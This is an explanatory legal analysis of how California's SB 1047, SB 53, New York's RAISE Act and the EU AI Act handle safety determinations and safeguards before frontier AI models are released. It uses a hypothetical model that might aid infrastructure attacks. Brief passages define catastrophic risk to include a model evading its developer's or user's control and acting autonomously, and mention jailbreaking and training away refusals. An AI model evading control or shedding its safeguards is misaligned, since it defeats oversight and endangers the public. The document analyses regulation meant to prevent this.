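# Safety determinations and reasonable safeguards before frontier AI models are released: what the law requires

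## What does a pre-deployment safety determination decide?

A pre-deployment safety determination is a finding, recorded by a developer or a public authority before an artificial intelligence (AI) model is trained or released, on whether the model's risk is low enough to proceed. The legal problem arises when a company has trained a powerful model and wants to release it, but cannot show that it is harmless and has no proof that it is dangerous. Somebody has to decide whether the company may release the model, and under what conditions.

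In 2024, the California Legislature considered *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, whose early versions relied on a "positive safety determination" by the developer. Both houses passed a much-changed text, which the governor vetoed on September 29, 2024, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). California and New York have since enacted different laws, the European Union (EU) regulates the same kind of model under its AI Act, and US senators were negotiating a federal rule in September 2026.

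Suppose a developer with revenues of more than $500 million a year has trained Model A using 2 × 10^26 computing operations, at a compute cost of about $280 million. Testers then examined the model and could not rule out that it would help someone attack critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as a power grid or a water supply whose failure would badly damage public safety or the economy.

### Which models, and what counts as release

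Model A is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the top of current capability. That definition is too vague for a statute, so most of these texts set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs). The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, which is in force, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which rewrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has the same threshold. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original act on December 19, 2025 and the amendment on March 27, 2026, and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

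The EU threshold is lower. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which is in force, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". Model A's training compute is twice the American threshold and twenty times the European one.

The final text of the California Legislature's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would initially have required a compute cost above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use the developer's revenue instead of compute cost. A company that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, as Model A's developer did, is a "large frontier developer" and has the heavier duties.

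A count of operations is only a proxy for capability and doesn't measure whether Model A can break into a water utility. It is practical because developers can tell before training whether the law will apply, and outsiders can check. SB 53 includes both considerations in its criteria for future revisions of its definitions. But better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, so SB 1047's April 2024 version also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to match the performance of a 10^26 model. Article 51 directs the European Commission to amend the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve, and lets it decide to classify a model as one with systemic risk, taking listed criteria into account.

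The texts differ on how they treat a model used only inside the company that developed it. In SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, other than mainly for development or evaluation. If the developer of Model A uses it to work on its own software, it has not deployed the model, though a large developer must still assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. The final SB 1047 would have imposed its pre-release duties before the developer used the model for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, as well as before release. The EU rule depends on "placing on the market", which the EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines as first making a model available on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anybody pays.

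### Lacking a capability and containing one

A capability is something that a model can do or can help a person do. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that keeps a capability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring accounts for misuse, or securing the model's weights so that no one can copy them. The remaining risk is the risk that the safeguards do not remove in practice. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a safeguard can reduce risk by making a harm less likely or less severe without changing the capability.

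The developer of Model A could therefore say that release is safe enough after finding either that the model lacks the capability to help with an attack on infrastructure, or that it has or may have the capability but the safeguards contain it. People often describe both cases as "safe", but the April 8, 2024 version of SB 1047 distinguished them. It required developers without a determination to write a safety protocol giving reasonable assurance either that they would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that their safeguards would be "sufficient to prevent critical harms" from the use of that capability.

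A positive safety determination could rest only on the absence of a hazardous capability. The developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had such a capability or might come close to one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications, expressly including the removal of safeguards. A capability also counted if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to bring it out. So if Model A refuses to write attack code because its developer taught it to refuse, the refusal is evidence that the capability is contained, not that it is missing. The strength of that evidence depends on how the model is released. The developer can watch for misuse while Model A runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, it can no longer do so, and anyone with the skill can train the refusals away.

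The two findings also differ in the effect of not knowing whether a model has a dangerous capability, and this difference matters most for Model A. Its testers established neither that it could help attack infrastructure nor that it could not. If the test is whether a developer can exclude a capability, "we don't know" has the same legal effect as "yes", and the developer of Model A gets no determination. If the test is whether the remaining risk is unreasonable, someone must still estimate how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how far the safeguards reduce it. The exclusion test is stricter and gives the developer less room to rationalise a release, but it requires proving a negative, which becomes harder as models become more capable. The remaining-risk test can accommodate a capable model behind strong safeguards, but it requires a judgement about what counts as "unreasonable".

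The final version of SB 1047 turned the two inquiries into successive steps. Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, then take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model.

### Four legal designs

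Lawmakers have used or considered four ways of tying release to a judgement about safety.

- A determination that lifts duties. Under SB 1047 as it stood in April 2024, a developer that could make a positive safety determination was spared most of the precautions that the bill imposed on other developers of covered models, including a shutdown capability and a written safety protocol.
- A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The final, vetoed text of SB 1047 contained one, and so did the original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), before the 2026 amendment repealed and replaced it.
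- A duty to publish and follow one's own framework. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require a large developer to write down how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, publish the document and comply with it.
- A government power to approve or block. In Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, sources close to the talks described a plan to let the US government block models that it deems unsafe, with a right of challenge in federal court. That was on September 11, 2026, and the senators had not agreed on a text.

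One law can combine these designs. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzes the March 20 version of the bill, under which a developer that failed to reach a positive determination could still release its model. That version called for reasonable safeguards against misuse and requirements for anyone building on the model, and it barred release only if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer of Model A would have been in this position. Without a positive determination, it would have faced heavier duties, but a separate judgement would have decided whether it could release the model.

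Under a ban on unreasonable risk, the developer decides for itself whether to release a model and answers for that decision afterwards if the attorney general thinks it was wrong. A licensing scheme would require an official's approval before release. A California Assembly committee analysis defended SB 1047 on this ground, denying that the bill created "a state-sponsored licensing regime" and describing its prohibition as one for extreme cases.

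The framework duty leaves even more to the company. SB 53 does not itself forbid the release of Model A. The developer must explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to deploy. If the framework commits the company to holding back any model whose testers cannot exclude help with infrastructure attacks, releasing Model A breaks the law, because the law requires compliance with the framework, but if the framework allows release with monitoring, the same release is lawful. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on putting SB 53 into practice, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. It lists New York and Illinois among the states that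 have adopted similar frameworks. Whether that trust is justified depends largely on what companies choose to promise, since a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

The Senate negotiators were also discussing powers other than blocking. In Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), published four days after the first report, a Senate aide and a lobbyist said the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

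### What harm the determination is about

No model is free of risk, so each legal text has to define the harm that developers must look for. The definitions are similar enough that a reader could mistake one for another.

| Text and status | Term | Scale of harm | Route to the harm | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, version of April 8, 2024 (bill, later amended) | Hazardous capability | Mass casualties from weapons; at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or autonomous conduct; threats of comparable severity | Use of the model to enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or autonomous conduct that would violate the Penal Code; the harm must be significantly harder to cause without a covered model | No separate list |
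| SB 1047, final text of August 2024 (vetoed) | Critical harm | Mass casualties or, except for the weapons route, at least $500 million in damage; other grave harms of comparable severity | The same weapons; a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that the model conducts or gives precise instructions for; harmful conduct with limited human oversight that would be a serious enough crime in a human | Information reasonably accessible to an ordinary person elsewhere; harm from combined software to which the model did not materially contribute; harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable |
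| SB 53 (enacted September 29, 2025; in force) | Catastrophic risk | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | Expert-level help with the same weapons; a cyberattack, or conduct amounting to murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight; evading the control of developer or user | Information publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model; lawful federal activity; harm from combined software to which the model did not materially contribute |
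| Amended RAISE Act (signed March 27, 2026; effective January 1, 2027) | Catastrophic risk | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, Article 3 (in force) | Systemic risk | A significant impact on the Union market; no figures | The models' reach, or actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale across the value chain | No separate list |

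A criminal group might use Model A to plan a cyberattack on a water utility, carry out the attack itself, and cause $700 million in damage without killing anyone. Under the April 2024 bill, the model's ability to help in this way would be a hazardous capability if the group would have found the attack significantly harder without a covered model. Under the final SB 1047, the damage would be a critical harm if the model supplied precise instructions. SB 53 would not cover the case, because the damage is under a billion dollars and because that law counts a cyberattack only when the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. Since humans ran this attack, SB 53 would exclude it even if the damage were $2 billion.

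The developer of Model A could therefore argue that the danger that worried its testers is not a catastrophic risk under California law, insofar as the model only advises human hackers. That argument fails if Model A can carry out such an attack by itself and the likely damage is large enough. An agent that a hacker points at a target and leaves to work overnight falls between these two cases, and the definition has no test for how much supervision is "meaningful". The European definition does not distinguish between advising and acting. It also sets no numerical threshold, so the company has to work out for itself when an effect on public security is significant enough.

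The exclusions for public information set the baseline against which a developer measures what its model adds. If a smaller model, below every threshold, already explained the same attack to anyone who asked, it would have been part of that baseline under both versions of SB 1047, and Model A might have added little. SB 53 excludes information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, its term for general-purpose models of any size. A developer in California therefore cannot bring Model A within that exclusion by showing that another chatbot already provides the information.

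## What did California's 2024 bill require without a positive determination?

SB 1047 never became law. Section 22603 of the bill listed what a developer would have had to do, from planning a training run to reporting every year on a released model. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 9–0 on April 2, 2024, and the Senate amended it on April 8. The California Legislature's April 8 text was the last version to use the term "positive safety determination".

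### Asking before training

Subdivision (a) required the developer of a covered model (the bill's term for a model above its thresholds), before training it, to "determine whether it can make a positive safety determination". The duty did not apply to derivative models, which are copies or modified versions of an existing model. A developer could comply by properly considering the question and concluding that it could not make a positive determination.

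CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill and described it as requiring developers to make a positive determination before they started training. A coalition led by the Chamber called this a catch-22, because developers would need the determination before training a model but could only support it by testing the trained model. Committee staff rejected the argument in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), pointing to the word "whether". They thought most developers would probably be unable to make a determination before training. Subdivision (b) supports the staff's reading, because it consists entirely of rules for training a model that has no determination.

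The California Legislature's April 16 amendment removed the ambiguity by changing "shall determine" to "may determine". It also renamed the finding a "limited duty exemption", which better described its effect. Committee amendments in the California Assembly's *SB 1047* later proposed eliminating the exemption.

When deciding whether it could rule out a hazardous capability, a developer had to account for later changes to the model, including further training, removal of safeguards, access to tools or data, and combination with other software. The bill did not specify how large the safety margin had to be.

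The developer of Model A would therefore have had to ask, with no model yet to test, whether a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, then fine-tuned by intrusion specialists and connected to hacking tools, might come close to enabling $500 million of damage to a power grid. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that models' average performance rises predictably with training compute, but that performance on any individual task is harder to predict. Breaking into a grid's control system is one such task, so the developer would have had little basis for ruling it out in advance and could not honestly have made a positive determination for Model A.

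### The comparison shortcut

The bill gave developers one way to make a positive determination without testing their own model. The model qualified if it would perform worse than a reference model on all the relevant benchmarks, which are standard tests of general performance, and did not have greater general capability. The reference model had to be either one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or one that already had a positive determination.

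The reasoning is that a weaker model should not be able to do harm that a stronger one cannot. The blogger Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, later praised the exemption because developers whose models were behind the most capable harmless ones only had to point that out. If a rival had trained a better model than Model A, tested it and made a determination, Model A's developer could have relied on that finding and avoided most of section 22603, unless Model A scored higher on any relevant benchmark.

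At first, developers would probably have had no determination to rely on. Wiener told the committee that the largest existing models were believed to have used only about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's compute threshold. The first company to cross the threshold would have had to do the testing, and companies with weaker models could then have benefited from it. A competent developer would rarely have benefited from comparing its model with one outside the bill's scope, because a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations should normally outperform one trained with half as many or fewer.

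The shortcut also relied on general scores as evidence about a specific danger. A developer might train Model A heavily on security software, leaving it worse than the rival's model at law and mathematics but better at attacking a water utility. The words "general capability" do not clearly cover that case. The scores could also mislead if the rival had tuned its model to the benchmarks, inflating the scores that Model A had to stay below. Because one determination could rest on another, an error in the first could affect every model that relied on it.

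Committee staff asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used", a phrase in the definition of a covered model. The shortcut depended on the same benchmarks, so the uncertainty affected both who came under the bill and who could obtain relief from it. A developer could not use the shortcut for the strongest model it had built if that model beat every model with a determination on at least some of the tests.

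### Certifying an answer, and getting it wrong

A developer that made a determination before training had to send a certification, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new office the bill would have created in California's Department of Technology. The certification had to give the basis for the determination. The Division did not have to approve the certification.

Perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities would not have qualified. This point caused confusion for months. In September, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), which discussed a later version of the bill, listed the meaning of perjury among the things opponents had misrepresented.

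The bill had a separate rule for errors made in good faith. Suppose Model A's developer certified that it expected the model to score below a rival's exempt model, began training, and then found that the finished model scored higher. The developer would still have counted as complying with subdivision (a) if it reported the error to the Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had complied with the precautions in subdivision (b).

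The rule protected a developer only if it reported its mistake within 30 days of the end of training, so one that discovered the mistake on day 45 would have been too late. Yet the bill required capability testing after training only for models without a determination, so a developer that had used the shortcut had no express duty to run the tests that might reveal its error in time. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary on the amended bill, includes a flow chart in which such a developer monitors events in case it was mistaken. That is sensible advice, but section 22603 did not expressly require it.

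Subdivision (h) denied relief to a developer that relied on an "unreasonable" determination, meaning an inaccurate one that resulted from ignoring reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in testing. An honest but careless developer could therefore have satisfied the good-faith rule and still lost its protection under subdivision (h). The April 16 amendment resolved this conflict by providing that a determination would not count as unreasonable if the developer reported its good-faith error on time. The transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024) shows that Wiener listed this change when he presented the bill on April 23.

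The practical value of a determination depended on when the developer made it. Under the April 8 text, the main duties fell as follows.

| Duty | Determination before training | Determination after training | No determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify the basis for the determination | Upon making it, under penalty of perjury | Later, with test methods and results | Does not arise |
| Take the precautions in subdivision (b) | No | Until the determination | Yes |
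| Test capabilities after training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meet the release conditions in subdivision (d) | No | No | Yes |
| Certify compliance every year | No | No | Yes |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Training without a determination

Model A has no determination, so its developer would have had to meet the duties in subdivision (b) before training and for as long as the model lacked one. Those duties included protecting the model, physically and technically, against theft, unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification, in proportion to the risks. The developer would also have had to plan for "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for skilled attackers with significant resources.

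The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. This meant stopping the model, and all copies and derivative models, on every computer and storage device within the "custody, control, or possession of a person", including machines provided remotely by agreement. The definition used "a person" where one would expect "the developer". If this meant the developer, a company that published its model's weights would not have had to stop copies on strangers' computers. Read literally, the definition covered those copies too, and no developer could have met that requirement.

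Next, the developer had to implement all "covered guidance". This included applicable guidance and standards from the Frontier Model Division, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (a federal agency), and standard-setting organizations. It also included industry best practices, such as the precautions and tests that developers of comparable models used, and standards that experts in academia or the nonprofit sector generally recognized. If Model A's main competitor hired outside hackers to test each new model against industrial control systems, Model A's developer might have had to do the same.

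Wiener had deliberately left the definition open because the field would keep changing and nobody could yet specify all the appropriate guidelines. But Senate Judiciary Committee staff thought the language was arguably too vague. The April 16 amendment removed the standards of academic experts, nonprofits and standard-setting organizations, and limited the rest to guidance relevant to managing safety risks from models that may have hazardous capabilities.

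The most detailed duty was to write and follow a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the model would lack a hazardous capability or that safeguards would prevent critical harm. It also had to identify specific tests and the results that would be sufficient to exclude such a capability, so the developer had to decide what counted as passing before it had a model to test. Model A's protocol might have called for specialists to fine-tune the model, give it tools and spend six weeks using it to attack a replica of a utility's network. The developer could then have excluded the capability only if these specialists did no better than others working without the model.

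The protocol had to be detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure and readily check whether the developer had complied with the protocol. The developer also had to describe what would trigger a full shutdown, put senior staff in charge of implementation, review the protocol every year and give the Division a copy. If it changed the protocol, it had to send an updated copy within 10 business days, so the state would have had evidence if a developer lowered its pass mark after a bad result.

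The requirement for independent checking was weaker, because the developer had to conduct audits but had to involve third parties only "as appropriate". In comments that the Senate Judiciary Committee printed, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, objected that large technology companies should not assess themselves. It asked lawmakers either to let the Division audit developers or to require audits by third parties that the Division had certified.

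Even with these measures in place, the developer could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained that an individual, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The blog post *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* found this rule less sensible than the bill's others, because a developer can test a model for danger after training it, but the rule seems to require the answer before training starts.

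That objection is fair for a wholly new model, but a developer may have other evidence. A smaller version of the same design might already have helped testers break into a control network, or the company's security might be so poor that the finished weights would be easy to steal. Either would be a good reason to hold off on training. Model A's developer has no such evidence and has secured its systems, so it can reasonably go ahead. The fact that it can't rule out a capability does not by itself show that the risk of training is unreasonable.

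### Testing the finished model

Once training ended, subdivision (c) required the developer to test the model's capabilities under its protocol thoroughly enough to decide whether it could make the determination it had not made earlier. The specialists would now have a trained model to fine-tune and connect to tools. If the results met the protocol's standard, the developer could make the determination and the release conditions would not apply.

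A developer that succeeded at this stage had to send the Division a certification of compliance, including the basis for its determination and the specific methods and results of its tests. The certification was due "within 90 days and no more than 30 days after initiating" commercial, public or widespread use of the model, but the bill did not state when the 90 days began.

The most sensible reading is that the certification was due 90 days after the determination or 30 days after release, whichever came first. If a developer made its determination on June 1 and released the model on June 11, the certification would be due on July 11. If it released the model on August 20 instead, the certification would be due on August 30, when the 90 days ran out. But someone could also read both periods as starting on the day of release, in which case the 90-day limit would never matter.

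Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee repeated the puzzling phrase in their analysis and suggested making this certification consistent with the one required before training. The April 16 amendment required the certification to be made under penalty of perjury but kept the two periods. On either reading, the developer could release the model before filing anything about the determination, so the state would learn of the company's decision only after it was made.

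Model A's test results remain inconclusive, so it reaches the release stage without a determination.

### The conditions for release

The lack of a positive determination would not by itself have barred release; otherwise, subdivision (d) would have had no purpose. At the April 23 hearing, Wiener said that some people wanted licensing and government approval before deployment, and that he had included neither in the bill. Model A's developer would have decided whether to release it, subject to the conditions in subdivision (d).

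The developer first had to implement "reasonable safeguards and requirements" with three aims. The first was to prevent an individual from using the hazardous capabilities of the model, or of a derivative model, to cause a critical harm. Model A already has trained refusals and account monitoring, so its developer might also check the identity of customers who want security features.

The developer also had to prevent an individual from using the model to create a derivative model that was then used to cause a critical harm. If the developer let customers fine-tune Model A on its servers, it could inspect the data they uploaded and test the resulting models. Publishing the weights would have made such misuse much harder to prevent.

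The developer also had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could accurately and reliably trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harms, to the model and to the user responsible. If an agent running on Model A broke into a utility's network, for example, records of its actions and verified customer accounts could help investigators find who was behind the attack. Such records would not stop the intrusion, though they might deter a customer who knew about them.

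Speakers at the April 23 hearing disagreed about how much the developer had to achieve. Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill focused on developers' liability for failing to block every conceivably harmful use, even when third parties had jailbroken the model (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards). Wiener said he was not asking for perfection and that nobody could reduce risk to zero.

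The wording mostly supports Wiener, because it required reasonable safeguards rather than a guaranteed result. But "prevent" is stronger than "reduce", and only the attribution aim was qualified by "to the extent reasonably possible". A lawyer for the state could have argued that this phrase was deliberately left out of the other two aims. The outcome would have depended largely on what a court considered reasonable.

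Subdivision (d) next required the developer to provide "reasonable requirements" to developers of derivative models, so that individuals could not use those models to cause critical harm. Model A's developer might have met this requirement through license terms that prohibited removing safeguards and required new tests after fine-tuning. The bill did not specify what the terms should contain or how the developer should enforce them.

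Finally, the bill barred the developer from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained that an individual could use the hazardous capabilities of the model, or of a derivative model, to cause a critical harm. The same test findings might have led to different results depending on how the developer planned to release the model. Model A's developer could reasonably decide to offer it through its own servers if monitoring worked well and it could quickly close suspicious accounts. Publishing the weights would remove those protections, so the developer might have to conclude that it could not release the model that way.

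This prohibition had a gap because it mentioned only potential harm by an individual, while the rule on training also covered potential harm by "the covered model itself." If Model A might attack a network without anyone directing it to, that risk could count against training the model but, on a literal reading, not against releasing it. The April 16 amendment left the prohibition unchanged but partly closed the gap by requiring other reasonably necessary measures before release to prevent the exercise of hazardous capabilities or manage the resulting risks.

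### Duties and penalties after release

A developer that released a model without a determination had to report on it every year. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign a certification that the developer had complied with section 22603. The certification had to describe the hazardous capabilities that the model had or might reasonably have, give the results of the capability testing, and assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent harm. An officer of Model A's developer would have had to state in writing what the model might do to a power grid and how the safeguards might fail. The April 16 amendment placed this certification under penalty of perjury too.

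The bill also required all developers of covered models to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of an incident, or of facts that gave them reason to believe one had occurred. Incidents included a critical failure of technical controls and the unauthorized use of a hazardous capability. Theft of a model's weights counted only if the model had no positive determination, so the theft of Model A's weights would have required a report.

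The attorney general was responsible for enforcement and could ask a court for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's non-labor development cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. If the $280 million spent on compute for Model A were its entire non-labor cost, the limits would be $28 million and $84 million. The court could also issue an injunction or order the developer to delete the model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

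## Why did California drop the determination, and what replaced it?

The California Legislature renamed the positive safety determination in April 2024, reworded its standard of proof in early June, and removed it after a committee hearing on June 18. The final version of SB 1047, which both houses passed and sent to the governor, gave every developer of a covered model the same basic duties and prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable.

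| Version of SB 1047 | Finding that lifted duties | Standard for the finding | Rule if an unreasonable risk remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8, 2024 | Positive safety determination | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability | "Refrain" from release |
| April 16, 2024 | Limited duty exemption | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| June 5, 2024 | Limited duty exemption | "Reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability | Unchanged |
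| Amendments proposed for the June 18 hearing | None | None | No release if the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm |
| Enrolled text, August 2024 (vetoed) | None | None | No release if the model "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm |

### From exclusion to assurance

The California Legislature's April 16 amendment renamed the determination and made it optional, but a developer still had to exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability. The June 5 amendment instead required "reasonable assurance", which it said did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Zvi considered this change a good clarification because it matched how he had already read the bill.

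The new wording could still have changed the outcome of a close case. Suppose specialists had spent six weeks using Model A to attack a replica of a utility's network and had failed, but one of them suspected that they would have succeeded with better tools. Under the April wording, a cautious lawyer could have said that the developer had not excluded that possibility, but the June wording would have let the developer argue that six weeks of failure gave it reasonable assurance. Model A's actual test results are inconclusive, so they would not have met either standard.

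The June 5 amendment also changed the baseline for a hazardous capability. Developers previously had to ask whether a harm would be significantly harder to cause without access to a covered model. The amendment narrowed this to covered models without an exemption, so the baseline now included exempt models. Zvi welcomed this change too, because he thought the old comparison could have become absurd.

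But the new baseline could rise over time. If each exempt model made an attack on a water utility only slightly easier than the last, no developer would have crossed the threshold, even though the tenth model might be far more dangerous than the first.

### The catch-22

Thirteen days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered amendments that would remove the exemption. Its staff relied partly on the California Chamber of Commerce, which repeated its argument that the bill put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" because they had to make a finding before training a model, but only tests of the trained model could support that finding.

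The argument fails because, as in the April version, a developer without an exemption could train its model under safeguards, test it, and then claim the exemption. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* describes the same process and treats it as available even to a developer that chose not to seek an exemption.

The Chamber had better grounds for a narrower complaint that developers had to write down, before training, which tests and results would be enough to give reasonable assurance. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, conceded in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that testing can be iterative and that a developer might not be able to specify its tests in advance. The August amendments he describes required developers to record specific tests before release instead of before training.

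The Assembly staff accepted the catch-22 argument, which Senate staff had rejected in April, and objected that developers had to assess a model "before it exists". The Assembly staff did not mention the provision for an assessment after training, although it appeared, crossed out, in their marked-up copy of the bill.

### Is compute a sign of risk or a reason to check?

The Assembly staff's better argument was that the bill assumed advanced models are inherently risky above a certain amount of compute, so it made little sense to exempt some of those models completely. Their amendments would have required every developer of a covered model to set up a governance program and carry out a basic risk assessment.

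The staff were right that the exemption contradicted the rest of the bill if crossing 10^26 operations is itself evidence of danger. But if the threshold only identifies which developers need to check their models, exempting a developer that has checked and found no danger fits the bill's purpose. The staff themselves wrote that models of this size "may end up being completely harmless". Their remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division change the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027.

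This would have moved the judgement from a company assessing one model to a state office assessing a whole class. The office would have had less reason than the company to call a risky model harmless. But a compute threshold treats two models of the same size alike, even if only one of them can attack a power grid. The staff also overstated the exemption's effect, because developers of exempt models still had to report some safety incidents.

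Ryan Greenblatt (2024), an AI safety researcher, regretted the removal in *Thoughts on SB-1047*. In a comment dated July 23, he wrote that the change probably made compliance notably more expensive and, as far as he could tell, did not improve safety. A company behind the frontier could no longer claim an exemption before it started training. A developer could still argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but without an exemption it would have extra costs. Greenblatt still thought the bill would probably do more good than harm.

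He is right about models that are harmless, since an audit cannot prevent an attack the model cannot help with. But the exemption depended on the developer's own finding, which could be wrong. A reasonable mistake would have lifted the duties to secure the weights and build a shutdown capability. An unreasonable mistake would have left those duties in place, but a company that believed its model was exempt might still have ignored them. Applying the duties to everyone protects against such mistakes.

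The value of that protection depends on how often developers would have been wrong. In June 2024 there was no record of this, since Assembly staff believed that existing models were still well below the threshold. The extra burden was probably tolerable, because by then the bill covered only new models trained with more than $100 million of compute and models fine-tuned on a very large scale.

The exemption had also become a political liability. Zvi complained in June that people had misrepresented it "over and over", even though it protected developers of harmless models.

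### From "refrain" to "shall not"

The committee rewrote the rule on release at the same time. In the June 5 text, a developer without an exemption had to "refrain" from releasing its model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use it to cause a critical harm. The staff noted that Merriam-Webster defines the word as keeping oneself from doing something, especially from following a passing impulse. They thought the bill therefore arguably required a developer only to try its best not to release a dangerous model, rather than banning the release.

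This reading is strained. A hospital visitor who is told to refrain from smoking doesn't comply by trying and failing. But a company facing a large penalty would have had a strong reason to make the argument, and the committee could easily prevent it. Its amendment provided that a developer "shall not" use a model commercially or publicly, or make it available for such use, if the risk was unreasonable.

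The new rule also counted harm that the model might cause by itself, which closed the gap in the April version.

The committee also deleted the rule against starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would instead have had to take other reasonable measures to prevent such risks. The prohibition then applied only after a model had been trained and could be examined, which removed the rest of the catch-22.

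### From assurance to reasonable care

In August, the bill's author replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. Reasonable care, the most common standard in tort law (the law of civil wrongs), is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

The committee's June amendments would have required Model A's developer to have a protocol that gave reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. The August text would instead have required a protocol whose protections, if carried out, would amount to reasonable care to avoid producing one. This shifted the focus from the result to the developer's conduct. A developer that did everything a sensible competitor would have done, but still could not say much about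 how the model would turn out, might have met the August standard and failed the June one. The enrolled text listed factors for judging reasonable care, including the quality of the developer's protocol.

### What the enrolled text required before release

Section 22603 of the California Legislature's enrolled text set four tasks for the developer before it released the model or put it to work internally. The developer had to:

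1. assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
2. record the tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing, and keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years;
3. take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against such a harm;
4. take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm that resulted, to the model.

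The developer could not release the model or deploy it internally if there was still an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

Model A's developer would have had trouble with the assessment because the bill did not define "reasonably capable" and the testers could neither show nor rule out that the model would help someone attack a power grid. The developer would have been prudent to record that it might. Recording a "no" would have gained it little, since it would still have had to keep its test records, publish its protocol and hire an auditor.

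Good evidence that a model lacked a capability could still help its developer, as Greenblatt had expected, but it no longer removed any of the developer's duties. It would mainly have reduced the safeguards the developer needed. For example, if a model can barely write working code, few safeguards against cyberattacks are "appropriate", and the remaining risk is unlikely to be unreasonable.

For Model A, appropriate safeguards might have included monitoring for attempts to probe industrial control systems and closing the accounts that made them. The developer would have needed records linking an attack to Model A. The April bill would also have required the developer to make the attack traceable to the user responsible. The enrolled text did not, though a developer that sold access to security features might still have wanted to know who its customers were.

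The developer then had to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. It did not have to count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But according to Calvin, the release of a bioweapon, for example, would still have counted as a critical harm if a model had helped someone do it by synthesizing obscure virology papers. By the same reasoning, Model A's developer could not have ignored an attack plan just because the model assembled it from public, though obscure, engineering manuals.

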